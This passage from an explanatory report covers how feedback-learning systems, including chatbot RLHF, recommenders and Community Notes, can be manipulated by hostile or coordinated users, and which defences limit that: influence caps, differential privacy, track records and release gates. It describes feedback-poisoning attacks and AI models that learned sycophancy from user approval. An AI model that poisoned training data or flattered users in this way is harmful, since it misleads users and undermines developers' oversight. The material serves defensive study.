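extra weight ≤ 2 + 0.1 × total trust of the users who rated the video

If somebody opens 1,000 untrusted accounts and uses them to promote a video that nobody else has rated, the accounts share a total weight of 2, so the video's score cannot exceed 19.6. That is the same limit as with two ordinary users. If one trusted user also rates the video highly, the total weight rises to 3.1, which allows a score of 29.6 and a recommendation.

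A dishonest trusted user is more dangerous, because she can vouch for her own fake accounts, which can then vouch for others. Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add at most four times her own trust to the rest of the network. On a video that nobody else has rated, she could control a weight of at most 7.5: 1 from her own account, 4 from vouches and 2.5 from the allowance for untrusted accounts. That is enough for a score of up to 60. The rule of three applies to accounts, so it is only as reliable as the platform's identity checks.

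Hoang and colleagues tested the trade-off in simulations with 30 users and 50 items, in which untrustworthy users scored everything the wrong way round. A small L protected the scores better when many users were untrustworthy, but a larger L gave more accurate scores when most were trustworthy.

### Capping influence on a trained model

A designer has to decide whether the cap applies to each user or to each piece of feedback. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proves Lipschitz resilience for a method that learns scores from ratings and comparisons together, but its bound limits the effect of each rating or comparison added or removed. Under such a bound, a user who submits 500 ratings may have 500 times as much influence as a user who submits one. Pulling the scores harder towards their defaults tightens the bound but makes them fit the data less well,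 as with a small L.

Developers can cap each user's influence on a language model's training by limiting how many examples the user contributes, limiting how far those examples together can move the model in one update, and adding random noise.

Limiting how many examples each user can contribute forces an attacker to open more accounts. If the attack needs 100 poisoned examples and each user may contribute 10, the attacker needs 10 accounts. The limit alone does not guarantee much, because some examples move the model far more than others.

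The next step deals with that. For each user i, the software averages the gradients of her examples. A gradient specifies how to change the weights to fit an example better, and its length indicates how strongly the example pushes. The software then shrinks any user's average gradient gᵢ that is longer than a chosen limit C, which is known as clipping:

clipped gradient = gᵢ × the smaller of 1 and C/|gᵢ|

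The update uses the mean of the clipped gradients. Suppose 1,000 users take part in an update, C is 1, and one user's gradient has a length of 50. Clipping reduces her contribution to the mean from 0.05 to 0.001. Because the software averages her examples first, sending more of them does not raise this limit.

Clipping caps a single update, but a user may take part in thousands of updates, and each small change alters the gradients that follow. A small change in the weights can also reverse a particular answer. A bound on each update therefore does not give a useful bound on what the finished model does, so the third step adds noise. If the noise is large compared with any one user's contribution, nobody can be sure from the finished model how that user voted, or whether they voted.

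The formal version of this is user-level differential privacy. For every possible outcome of training,

probability given the user's votes ≤ e^ε × probability if she had voted differently + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee. Researchers developed differential privacy to protect secrets, but it also limits influence, because an outcome that is very unlikely without a user's votes must remain fairly unlikely with them. Allouah and colleagues show that any Lipschitz-resilient voting rule, such as the regularised median, becomes differentially private if the designer adds noise in proportion to L.

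Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measured what this costs in useful feedback. They first show why a simpler method fails. A developer could flip each vote at random with some probability, as pollsters do when they ask embarrassing questions. To protect a user with m votes, the system has to divide ε among them, so it keeps each vote unchanged with probability

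1 / (1 + e^(−ε/m))

At ε = 3, a user with one vote has a 95% chance of keeping it. A user with 50 votes has a 51.5% chance of keeping each one, so her votes are little better than coin tosses.

Their own method adds noise to the gradients, but first checks that users broadly agree. In each update, it compares each user's average gradient with the others'. It drops users whose gradients are close to those of fewer than half of the group, keeps those whose gradients are close to at least two thirds, and decides at random for the rest. The remaining gradients lie near one another, so a single user can shift their mean only slightly, and less noise is needed to hide that user's contribution.

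The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 votes from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the same model before it had learned from any votes. At ε = 3, every private method they tried won fewer than half of the comparisons, so learning from the votes made the model worse. With a 2-billion-parameter model, their own method's win rate rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8.

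However, the guarantee at ε = 8 is weak. The factor e^ε is about 20 at ε = 3 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. If a harmful behaviour has a 1% chance of emerging without one user's votes, those votes could raise it to about 20% at ε = 3, and ε = 8 places no limit on it. At ε = 8, an outcome is sure to stay unlikely only if it was very unlikely to begin with, as when a one-in-a-million chance rises to 0.3%. These are worst cases, and a real user would usually have much less effect.

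The cost should fall as the number of users grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that any user-level private method must have an error of at least the order of

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m × n × ε)

where n is the number of users, m the number of votes from each, and d the number of quantities that the reward model has to learn. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the price of privacy. With ten times as many users, the first falls by a factor of about three and the second by a factor of ten. A product with millions of users might therefore afford a guarantee that ruined the feedback from 1,800.

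Having fewer votes per user also reduces the noise if the total number of votes stays the same. At ε = 3, the noise in Zhang and colleagues' method was 0.14 with 5 votes per user and 0.46 with 50, compared with 0.73 and 1.18 for ordinary clipping. Their method had less noise in eleven of the twelve settings they compared, but slightly more in the hardest one, with ε = 1 and 50 votes per user.

These guarantees do not cover everything the feedback attack uses. Zhang and colleagues protect only the votes and assume that the prompts and answers come from a public collection, but a hostile chatbot user also chooses the prompts. To guard against such a user, a developer would need the stronger form of the guarantee, which applies to everything a user contributes.

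### When users exaggerate

A user can distort a shared system without being hostile. Suppose the care robot from the earlier example asks both people for their preferred distance and uses the average. The care recipient wants 60 centimetres and the caregiver wants 120, so the robot stops at 90. If the caregiver says 180 instead, she gets the 120 she wants. If the care recipient then says 0, the robot is back at 90, and it can't learn what either person wants from their answers.

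A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The median is strategyproof for a single number when everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. If a third person prefers 80, the three preferences are 60, 80 and 120, and the median is 80. It stays at 80 if the caregiver reports 180 instead of 120. The regularised median is also strategyproof. A user whose score is above the result already pulls it up with her full weight, so reporting a higher score gains her nothing.

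Preferences about a chatbot's answers involve many qualities at once, which makes it much harder to get people to report them honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses training in which several people compare answers and each tries to steer the final behaviour towards what she likes. The paper proves that two existing methods designed for people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, she claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, which gives her more influence over the result.

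Making the method strategyproof can leave people less satisfied. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k people can end up with only 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best behaviour would give. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the version they use, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule fails if that voter disagrees with everybody else, and the second fails if nobody likes either option. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and people whose preferences largely agree would lose much less.

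Making a system strategyproof, so that no user can gain by misreporting her preferences, does not by itself limit how much influence one user has. For example, a system that always obeys one person gives her no reason to lie, but her influence over it is unlimited.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the system can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently, for example changing length without changing tone. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median of people's values for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. The method is only approximately strategyproof because the estimates are uncertain. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n here is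 the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain.

The pessimistic median is hard to combine with user-level privacy because it needs many comparisons from each person, while Zhang and colleagues' method needs less noise when each person contributes few. Their method is much better suited to chatbot users, who give an occasional thumbs-up. A company with a small group of paid annotators has enough data for the pessimistic median, and may also have more reason to worry about strategic answers, since each annotator has a larger share of the influence.

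### What a cap lets through

Both kinds of cap weaken quickly when users act together. Under Lipschitz resilience, the bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Under differential privacy, ε grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so three accounts at ε = 3 raise the factor from 20 to about 8,000. Checking identities helps stop one person from running many accounts, but it doesn't stop real people from coordinating. Hoang and colleagues mention reports that disinformation groups infiltrated Community Notes, Twitter's system for letting users vote on which explanatory notes to attach to posts.

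A cap on each user's influence does not stop a bias that most users share, even if they never coordinate. If ten thousand people each slightly prefer answers that flatter them, the system can learn to flatter while every one of them stays far below the cap. Taking the median of their feedback does not help either, because the median user has the same bias.

Caps also suppress knowledge that only a few people have. Suppose nine users approve of a chatbot's advice about a medicine, but the tenth, a pharmacist, knows that the dose is dangerous. The regularised median limits her influence exactly as it would limit that of a vandal who disagreed with nine honest users. Zhang and colleagues' method might drop her gradient from the update because it is far from everyone else's. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that, when each person scores only some of the items, no Lipschitz-resilient rule can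 always recover even what a majority of sufficiently active users agree on.

A cap restricts honest users most on new or obscure questions, where the system has learned least and their feedback is most useful. In the earlier calculation, a new care robot should have moved 80% of the way to wherever its user pulled it, and an experienced one 20%. If the user pulls 40 centimetres, the new robot should move 32 centimetres and the experienced one 8, so a cap of 10 centimetres per person holds back only the new one. Hostile users also face the least opposition on new or obscure questions, so raising the cap there for everybody would be risky. A developer could instead raise it only for users whose earlier feedback has proved right.

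## Giving users influence according to their track record

A system can let users earn more influence instead of capping everyone's at the same level. The pharmacist who warns about a dangerous dose would start with as little influence as a vandal, but hers would grow as her feedback proved right. This requires a way to check whose feedback was right. Sometimes the system can check later, as when somebody watches a film that others have recommended. Often there is never anything to check against, and the system can only compare users with one another.

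### An allowance that grows with good advice

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm, the Influence Limiter, for cases where the correct answer later becomes known. It predicts whether one person, the target, will like an item. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each can change the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the system can calculate how much each earlier rating raised or lowered the prediction's error.

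Every rater has an allowance, which is the most damage that her next rating can do. It starts at c/n, where n is the number of false identities the designer wants to guard against and c is the total damage the designer will tolerate from all of them. In a simple version, the prediction is a probability, and the error is its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the target likes the item, 0 if not). If a rating would move the prediction from p to q without any limit, then

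limited prediction = p + allowance × (q − p)

new allowance = old allowance + error before the rating − error after it

An allowance above 1 counts as 1 in the first line. The prediction moves only a fraction of the way, so the error, whose maximum is 1, can rise by at most that fraction. The allowance therefore never falls below zero.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 10, so a new rater starts with 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the prediction is always 0.5 before she rates. Without a limit, her rating would move it to 0.9 if she approves and to 0.1 if she doesn't.

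| Round | Allowance | Her rating | Limited prediction | Target's verdict | Change in error | New allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Approves | 0.540 | Likes it | −0.038 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.138 | Approves | 0.555 | Likes it | −0.052 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.191 | Disapproves | 0.424 | Dislikes it | −0.070 | 0.261 |
| 4 | 0.261 | Approves | 0.604 | Dislikes it | +0.115 | 0.146 |

She loses more from her mistake in round 4 than she gained in any earlier round, partly because she had more influence by then. If she had been right every time, she would have reached full influence after eight ratings. A rater who is always wrong does damage of 0.042 with her first rating and 0.024 with her second, and her total damage never reaches 0.1.

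Each identity can do net damage of at most c/n, so an attacker with n identities can do at most c in total. Under mild assumptions about the attacker's behavior, this limit holds however few of the raters are honest. Resnick and Sami also show that raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

The drawback is that the system ignores part of a new rater's good advice while she builds a track record. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost per honest rater, across all her ratings, is at most on the order of log(n/c). In the example, guarding against 100 identities instead of 10 means starting her at 0.01, so she needs 15 correct ratings in a row instead of 8 to reach full influence. Guarding against 1,000 identities raises that to 22. Each tenfold increase in protection therefore requires about seven more ratings, whereas a fixed cap keeps restricting her however good her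 record is.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Resnick and Sami prove that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from every genuine rater. Their proof uses false identities that rate at random. Someone who runs 1,000 of them can expect about one to answer its first ten yes-or-no questions correctly, so ten correct answers don't prove that a rater knows anything. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of false identities, because it would have to ignore everyone. Identity checks like Tournesol's therefore remain necessary.

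The guarantee covers only the damage a rating does to the current prediction. A rating can also distort later predictions, because recommenders reuse old ratings to work out which users have similar tastes. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat because recommenders use well-known methods, so an attacker can easily foresee the effect.

The guarantee also limits only net damage. A patient attacker can build up her allowance on a hundred films she has no stake in, then use it on the one she is paid to promote. The system still loses no more than c overall if every item matters equally, but that limit would offer little protection if the hundred items were film tips and the last was advice about a medicine. The method also relies on the target's verdict, so a target who enjoys flattery would increase the influence of raters who recommend flattering answers.

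Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, obtain a related guarantee without scoring individual raters. Their "linear" methods in effect blend two predictions, one based on honest data and one based on manipulated data. As the target rates more products, the blend shifts towards whichever data fit her ratings better. If manipulators supply a share r of the data and the target has rated m products, then

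average distortion ≤ (1/m) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the manipulated data. Suppose a system would predict correctly 80% of the time without manipulation, and manipulators supply 10% of the ratings. Under the bound, its accuracy is at least 75% once the target has rated 21 products. If manipulators supplied half the ratings, the target would need to rate 139. Because the bound applies to an average over products, predictions for any single product could still be badly wrong.

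### Judging raters when nobody reveals the answer

Feedback on a chatbot is rarely checked against a correct answer later, so a designer has to infer raters' reliability from how much they agree with one another. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, trace this approach to a method by Dawid and Skene. For each possible true answer, the method estimates how often each rater gives each response. It can start by assuming that the majority is right and estimating each rater's error rates on that basis. It then works out the likely answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

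With three raters and a yes-or-no question, simple algebra can do the same job. Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla each mark a long list of chatbot answers as right or wrong, and their errors are independent. If a rater's accuracy is a, let s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who never errs. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that

2 × agreement rate − 1 = s of one rater × s of the other

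Alice agrees with Ben 66% of the time and with Carla 66% of the time, while Ben and Carla agree with each other 58% of the time. The three products are therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, and

(s of Alice)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64

Alice's s is 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% each for Ben and Carla, although nobody has checked any answers. If Alice marks an answer as right and the other two mark it as wrong, her judgement gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is right, and theirs together give odds of (7/3)² = 5.4 to 1 that it is wrong. Alice is therefore more likely to be correct, with a probability of 62%, even though a majority vote would have overruled her.

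The agreement rates would be the same if each of the three raters were wrong as often as they seem to be right, so the method has to assume that raters generally do better than chance.

Raters' reliability can also change, and some raters misreport on purpose. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a method that adjusts each person's weight over time so that honest reporting is worthwhile. With this method, the accumulated loss from failing to identify the most accurate person grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds lead to about ten times the loss. Under plain averaging, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They tested the method only in simulations.

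### Finding the helpers and ignoring the trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) ran an early test of these ideas for chatbots in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small model to recognise unsafe messages from labels that simulated users supplied. There were only 200 messages in all, and each user labelled about ten. In the main test, half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

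The most successful method splits the data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on all the other parts and compares the model's predictions with the users' labels. It then drops every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. Finally, it drops any of the remaining users' labels that disagree with the predictions. The table gives the final model's error rate on clean messages.

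| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Drop all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Knowing who gave a label clearly helped, because trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly. But removing all of a user's labels worked less well than removing individual labels, since even trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. The combined method also discarded much useful feedback. In the main test, only 54% of the examples it removed should have been removed.

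"Gaslight" trolls submit only subtly unsafe messages and label them all as safe. The data then contain no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so there is little evidence against the trolls' labels, and all three filters in the table did worse than no filter. The attack with the invented animal was similar, since nobody else had voted on the question.

Ju and colleagues also examined 527 messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot. Here too, considering a user's other messages made the bad ones easier to find. Because they did not retrain BlenderBot 3, this part of the study does not show what the chatbot would have learned.

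Community Notes, the note-voting system on X (formerly Twitter), now checks raters' records on a large scale. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a person's ratings may count only after they have made at least 10, and people with a good record get more influence. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe a further filter that ignores anyone whose ratings match the system's own verdicts less than two thirds of the time.

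### When raters are wrong together

These checks treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, which fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Carla are still right 70% of the time, but now share many of their errors. Both are right about 62.5% of the answers and both are wrong about 22.5%, so they agree 85% of the time. The formula now estimates their accuracy at 92% each and Alice's at 69%. When the two of them contradict her, the system assigns a 98% probability to their answer, although Alice is right in 76% of those cases.

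Shared working conditions could have this effect on the paid raters who help train chatbots. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the judgements come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the average probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47. A reward model that fits those choices scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the alternative. Training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/0.1) ≈ 3.3.

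Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and it adds less information than the headcount suggests. For N raters who work in groups of k, with a correlation ρ between the judgements of people in the same group,

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured ρ among such raters. Most public evidence about strain comes from content moderators, whose work is different. The paper suggests checking whether raters' judgements drift during a session or change for many raters at once, such as after a policy change.

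A minority that is right is harder to handle, because agreement alone cannot distinguish it from one that is wrong. Each time the pharmacist contradicts nine confident laypeople, her estimated reliability falls, and the system gives her feedback less weight the next time. A fixed cap would at least leave her influence unchanged. The Influence Limiter would increase it, but only if the system later received confirmation that the dose was dangerous.

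When people differ in taste rather than accuracy, a system can avoid choosing between them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, including groups with incompatible tastes.

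If there are enough hostile raters, they can also change the standard that the system judges them by. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings in which some people marked down any note they thought helpful. When these people made up less than about 10% of raters, the two-thirds filter removed enough of them to prevent serious harm. At about 12%, they shifted the verdicts so far that the filter no longer classed them as unreliable, and the system published none of the truly helpful notes. The hostile raters did not need to coordinate, because each followed the same rule.

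### Coordinated clicks on "Not Interested"

Some feedback can't be checked against a right answer. Someone who clicks "Not Interested" on a video reports a preference, and the system has no obvious way to show that she is mistaken. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) investigated what a coordinated group could do with this button.

They studied a type of recommender, so far a research proposal, that promises to keep unwanted videos below a chosen level. It estimates the risk that a user will reject each video and filters out those above a threshold. To set the threshold, it looks at a sample of users and finds the mildest filter that keeps the average share of rejected videos below the target, α. Suppose K of the Q users in the sample are hostile and reject a share r of what they see. The share of unwanted videos that everyone else receives is then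 at most

α − r × K/(Q + 1), or zero if that is negative

The hostile users take up part of the permitted total, so the system has to filter more strictly for everyone. The other users see fewer unwanted videos, but they also lose many they would have liked. The recommender fills the gaps with videos they have already watched.

De Toni and colleagues tested this with data from Kuaishou, a large video-sharing platform. Forty hostile users, or 1% of the sample, reduced the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%, although they rejected at most 1% of the videos they saw. Quality was measured by nDCG, which is higher when the videos a user wants appear near the top of the list. When the hostile users rejected 10% of videos, up to 80% of other people's recommendations were repeats.

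Those are worst cases, in which the attackers know the platform's internal risk scores and reject the videos it considers safest. A more realistic group has to guess which videos those are, for instance by rejecting ones with many likes. When about eight hostile users rejected 10% of the videos they saw, quality fell by about 10% if they knew the scores and 2% if they had to guess. Groups that had to guess and rejected less than 1% of videos had hardly any effect.

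A small group of users can matter because ordinary users almost never reject videos. On Kuaishou, they reject about 0.002% of them. If 1% of users reject a tenth of the videos they see, they raise the average rejection rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is 50 times the ordinary rate.

The attackers could not choose what to suppress. Rejecting every video in one category reduced its visibility no more than rejecting the same number at random, because the threshold depends on how many videos people reject, not which ones. De Toni and colleagues also found that setting the threshold separately for each user reduces the harm. Separate thresholds suit a button that expresses taste, since one person's dislikes need not determine what another sees.

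Users who coordinate are not always attacking the system. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies fans who rearrange their playlists so that a music service recommends a favourite song to others. De Toni and colleagues report that fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could substantially raise a little-known artist's visibility. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a large group of users who deliberately interact with content that a minority likes. In simulation, this considerably improved the minority's recommendations and barely changed the model's overall accuracy. A filter that removed every coordinated group would also have blocked that improvement.

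### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Coordinated groups often consist of like-minded people, so one defence is to give more weight to feedback shared by people who usually disagree. X shows a community note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, Meta's version requires agreement among people who have disagreed about earlier notes.

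X's algorithm explains each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's leaning × note's leaning

It estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 90 raters have a leaning of +1 and 10 have a leaning of −1, all are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.17. The larger group gives the first note 1 and the smaller group gives it 0, so its average rating is 0.9. Both groups give the second note an average of 0.8. For the first note, helpfulness plus leaning must equal 0.83, and helpfulness minus leaning must equal −0.17. Its helpfulness is therefore 0.33 and its leaning is 0.5, so the system rejects it. The second note has a helpfulness of 0.63 and no leaning,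 so the system publishes it despite its lower average. (The real algorithm also shrinks its estimates towards zero.)

There is some evidence that this works. Goyal and colleagues cite studies which found that published notes reduce engagement with misinformation, and that people across party lines trust them more than labels written by a platform. Truong and colleagues consider the evidence on engagement mixed, especially for the period soon after a post appears. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published only 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, when most posts have passed their peak of attention. Truong and colleagues also cite a study which found that users never saw the accurate notes written for 74% of misleading posts.

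Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that the shortage of ratings is part of the problem. When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings and more varied notes, it withheld 30–40% of the helpful notes, even though every rater was honest and opinion was not polarised.

Coordinated raters did even more damage. When about 20% of raters marked down helpful notes with a particular leaning, the algorithm published none of those notes, while other notes were largely unaffected. If honest raters were polarised, or rated mostly their own side's notes or mostly the other side's, as few as 5% of raters could sometimes suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The simulated attackers had the advantage of knowing which notes were truly helpful. X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would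 be about 58,000 people, though an attack on a few notes might need far fewer. The simulated attacks were also easy to notice, because the share of targeted notes published fell from about 20% to 1%.

Goyal and colleagues combine agreement across groups with earned influence. The basic algorithm gives every rater an equal say on helpfulness once it has allowed for leaning. Their version gives each rater a weight and estimates

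helpfulness = sum of (weight × adjusted rating) / (sum of weight² + λ)

The adjusted rating is the rating minus the baseline, the rater's generosity and the effect of leaning. The constant λ keeps the estimated helpfulness of notes with few ratings near zero. A rater's weight depends on how closely her adjusted ratings have followed the estimated helpfulness of the notes she rated, so the weight of someone who rates at random falls towards zero.

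Goyal and colleagues show that a more obvious scheme, giving the most weight to the most predictable raters, backfires, although statisticians often weight measuring instruments this way. Someone who approves every note from her own side is highly predictable, so she would gain influence, while a thoughtful moderate who is harder to predict would lose it. On X's data, the weights from this scheme rose sharply with how strongly a rater leaned to one side.

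They tested their own version on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it matched the basic algorithm's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. Because nobody knows a note's true quality, they measured accuracy as closeness to the result that a very large number of ratings would give. The test therefore shows that the system reaches its eventual verdict sooner, but not that the verdict is right more often. In invented data with known quality, the weights reliably distinguished good raters from bad ones. Simulated coordinated attacks on real notes also moved their scores less than under the basic algorithm.

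A new rater in this scheme starts with a weight of 1, the same as everyone has under the basic algorithm, whereas the Influence Limiter starts her near zero. New raters can therefore help straight away, but new false accounts can also do harm until they build up a bad record. An attacker could also rate most notes honestly to keep her weight, then lie about the few that matter to her. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens naive attacks but does not guarantee protection against strategic ones.

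This approach is harder to apply to chatbots. The algorithm needs many people to rate the same item, but usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer. It also corrects only for biases that divide people, so it would not correct for a taste for flattery that all sides share.

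## Testing, confining and undoing updates

Caps and track records determine whose feedback counts. Developers can also test an update before release, limit whom it affects, and keep the means to reverse it, regardless of who gave the feedback.

### Held-out tests

In a held-out evaluation, developers test the updated system on examples it did not train on and compare its results with the current version's. If they release the update only when it passes, the test serves as a gate. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a small language model that trains on tasks it sets itself. A new version may score at most 5 percentage points lower on the test set of any earlier release, and at most 2 points lower on a fixed set of general tasks. Another check compares the running service's answers with those of the version that passed, in case the service has loaded the wrong one, and any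 check that nobody ran counts as failed.

Such gates can catch repairs that do harm. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes software that repeatedly retrains small models to fix their errors. On one benchmark, the software added 17 training examples aimed at the last two failures. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the software restored the previous version. On a spam filter, it alternated between adding examples of spam and of ordinary messages. Each repair overcorrected, much like the adjustments to Deming's funnel, and the gate rejected it.

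Gates also reject good updates. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on simulated robots. The gate rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse, though they note that the way they set the threshold nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions. A separate monitor that checked for drops in performance after release caught only 9 of the 12 bad versions.

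Some false rejections are unavoidable, because a test score is partly luck. If a system answers a fraction p of questions correctly, its score on n questions has

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on 400 questions, the standard error is 2 percentage points. If the gate allows a drop of 2 points from a known score of 80%, an update that is just as good as the current version will fail about one time in six. With 1,600 questions, it will fail about one time in 44. Small losses can also accumulate if the gate compares each version only with the previous one. Ten updates that each lose 1.5 points would all be within the limit, but the total loss would be 15 points.

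A gate can also approve a bad update if its measure leaves out something important. Qin and colleagues built a shield to block unsafe robot actions and judged it by the number of safety violations. The shield cut violations by 98–100% on five of six tasks, but the robots no longer completed any task because it discarded most of their actions.

### Staged release

After an update passes its tests, developers can expose it to real conditions gradually. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses. The new version runs alongside the existing process, and developers record its outputs, but nobody acts on them at first. A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests using 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and returning to the old version immediately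 if error-check results or user satisfaction get worse. According to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn first tries new behaviour in new, little-used parts of its customer support.

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will end the trial. Without one, a team that wants to launch can explain away whichever measure looks bad. But if the team tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The team may then start to ignore alarms, so the rule should rely on a few measures with stricter limits.

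Small trials can easily miss rare harms. If an update causes harm in a fraction p of conversations, then

probability that a trial of n conversations contains no case = (1 − p)ⁿ

A harm that occurs on average once in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 10,000 conversations, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000. Even if it does appear, somebody has to recognise it as harmful.

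Changing conditions can also make a trial misleading. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a team retrains a model because its data have shifted, the data may still be shifting during the trial, and the shift may have corrupted the new version. A recommender that learned from a holiday week could beat the old version throughout that week and do worse than it in January. Running both versions at the same time gives a fair comparison only for that week's conditions.

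### Why approval cannot test for an approval bias

Held-out examples can reveal whether a system has learned chance patterns in its training data, but not whether the score itself is faulty. Suppose users' approval equals an answer's quality plus its flattery, and an update lowers quality by 2 points and raises flattery by 5. Approval rises by 3, so training favours the update, and a test on new users will also show a rise of 3. A larger test would only measure that rise more precisely.

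In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots two years earlier. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a short code for each person. Then 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, had new conversations with both versions, the original model, and a model whose prompt described the user, without knowing which was which.

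People rated the two trained versions 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. An automatic grader scored the trained versions 0.50 points more sycophantic than the other models on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, after allowing for length and three other traits. Sycophancy may therefore account for about 1.1 points (0.50 × 2.25) of the trained versions' advantage. Longer and more specific answers probably account for more of it, but a launch test based on these ratings would still have counted the extra sycophancy as an improvement.

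To catch such a bias, developers need a measure that does not depend on approval. For example, they can ask the model factual questions in which the user states a false belief, and count how often it agrees. Replacing the users with a reward model may not help, since the reward models in *One Bias After Another* often favoured users' wrong answers too. Simulated users are also of limited use. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but picked the participant's own favourite in only 32% of trials, where chance would be 25%. This rose to 40% when GPT-4o judged the participant's real conversations instead of holding its own.

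### The checks OpenAI announced

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed a test that relied partly on user approval. At the time, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In its account of the episode that May, OpenAI announced several changes besides a test for sycophancy:

- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the evidence consisted only of indirect measures or testers' impressions.
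- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by its own experts.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try an "alpha" version and comment on it before launch.
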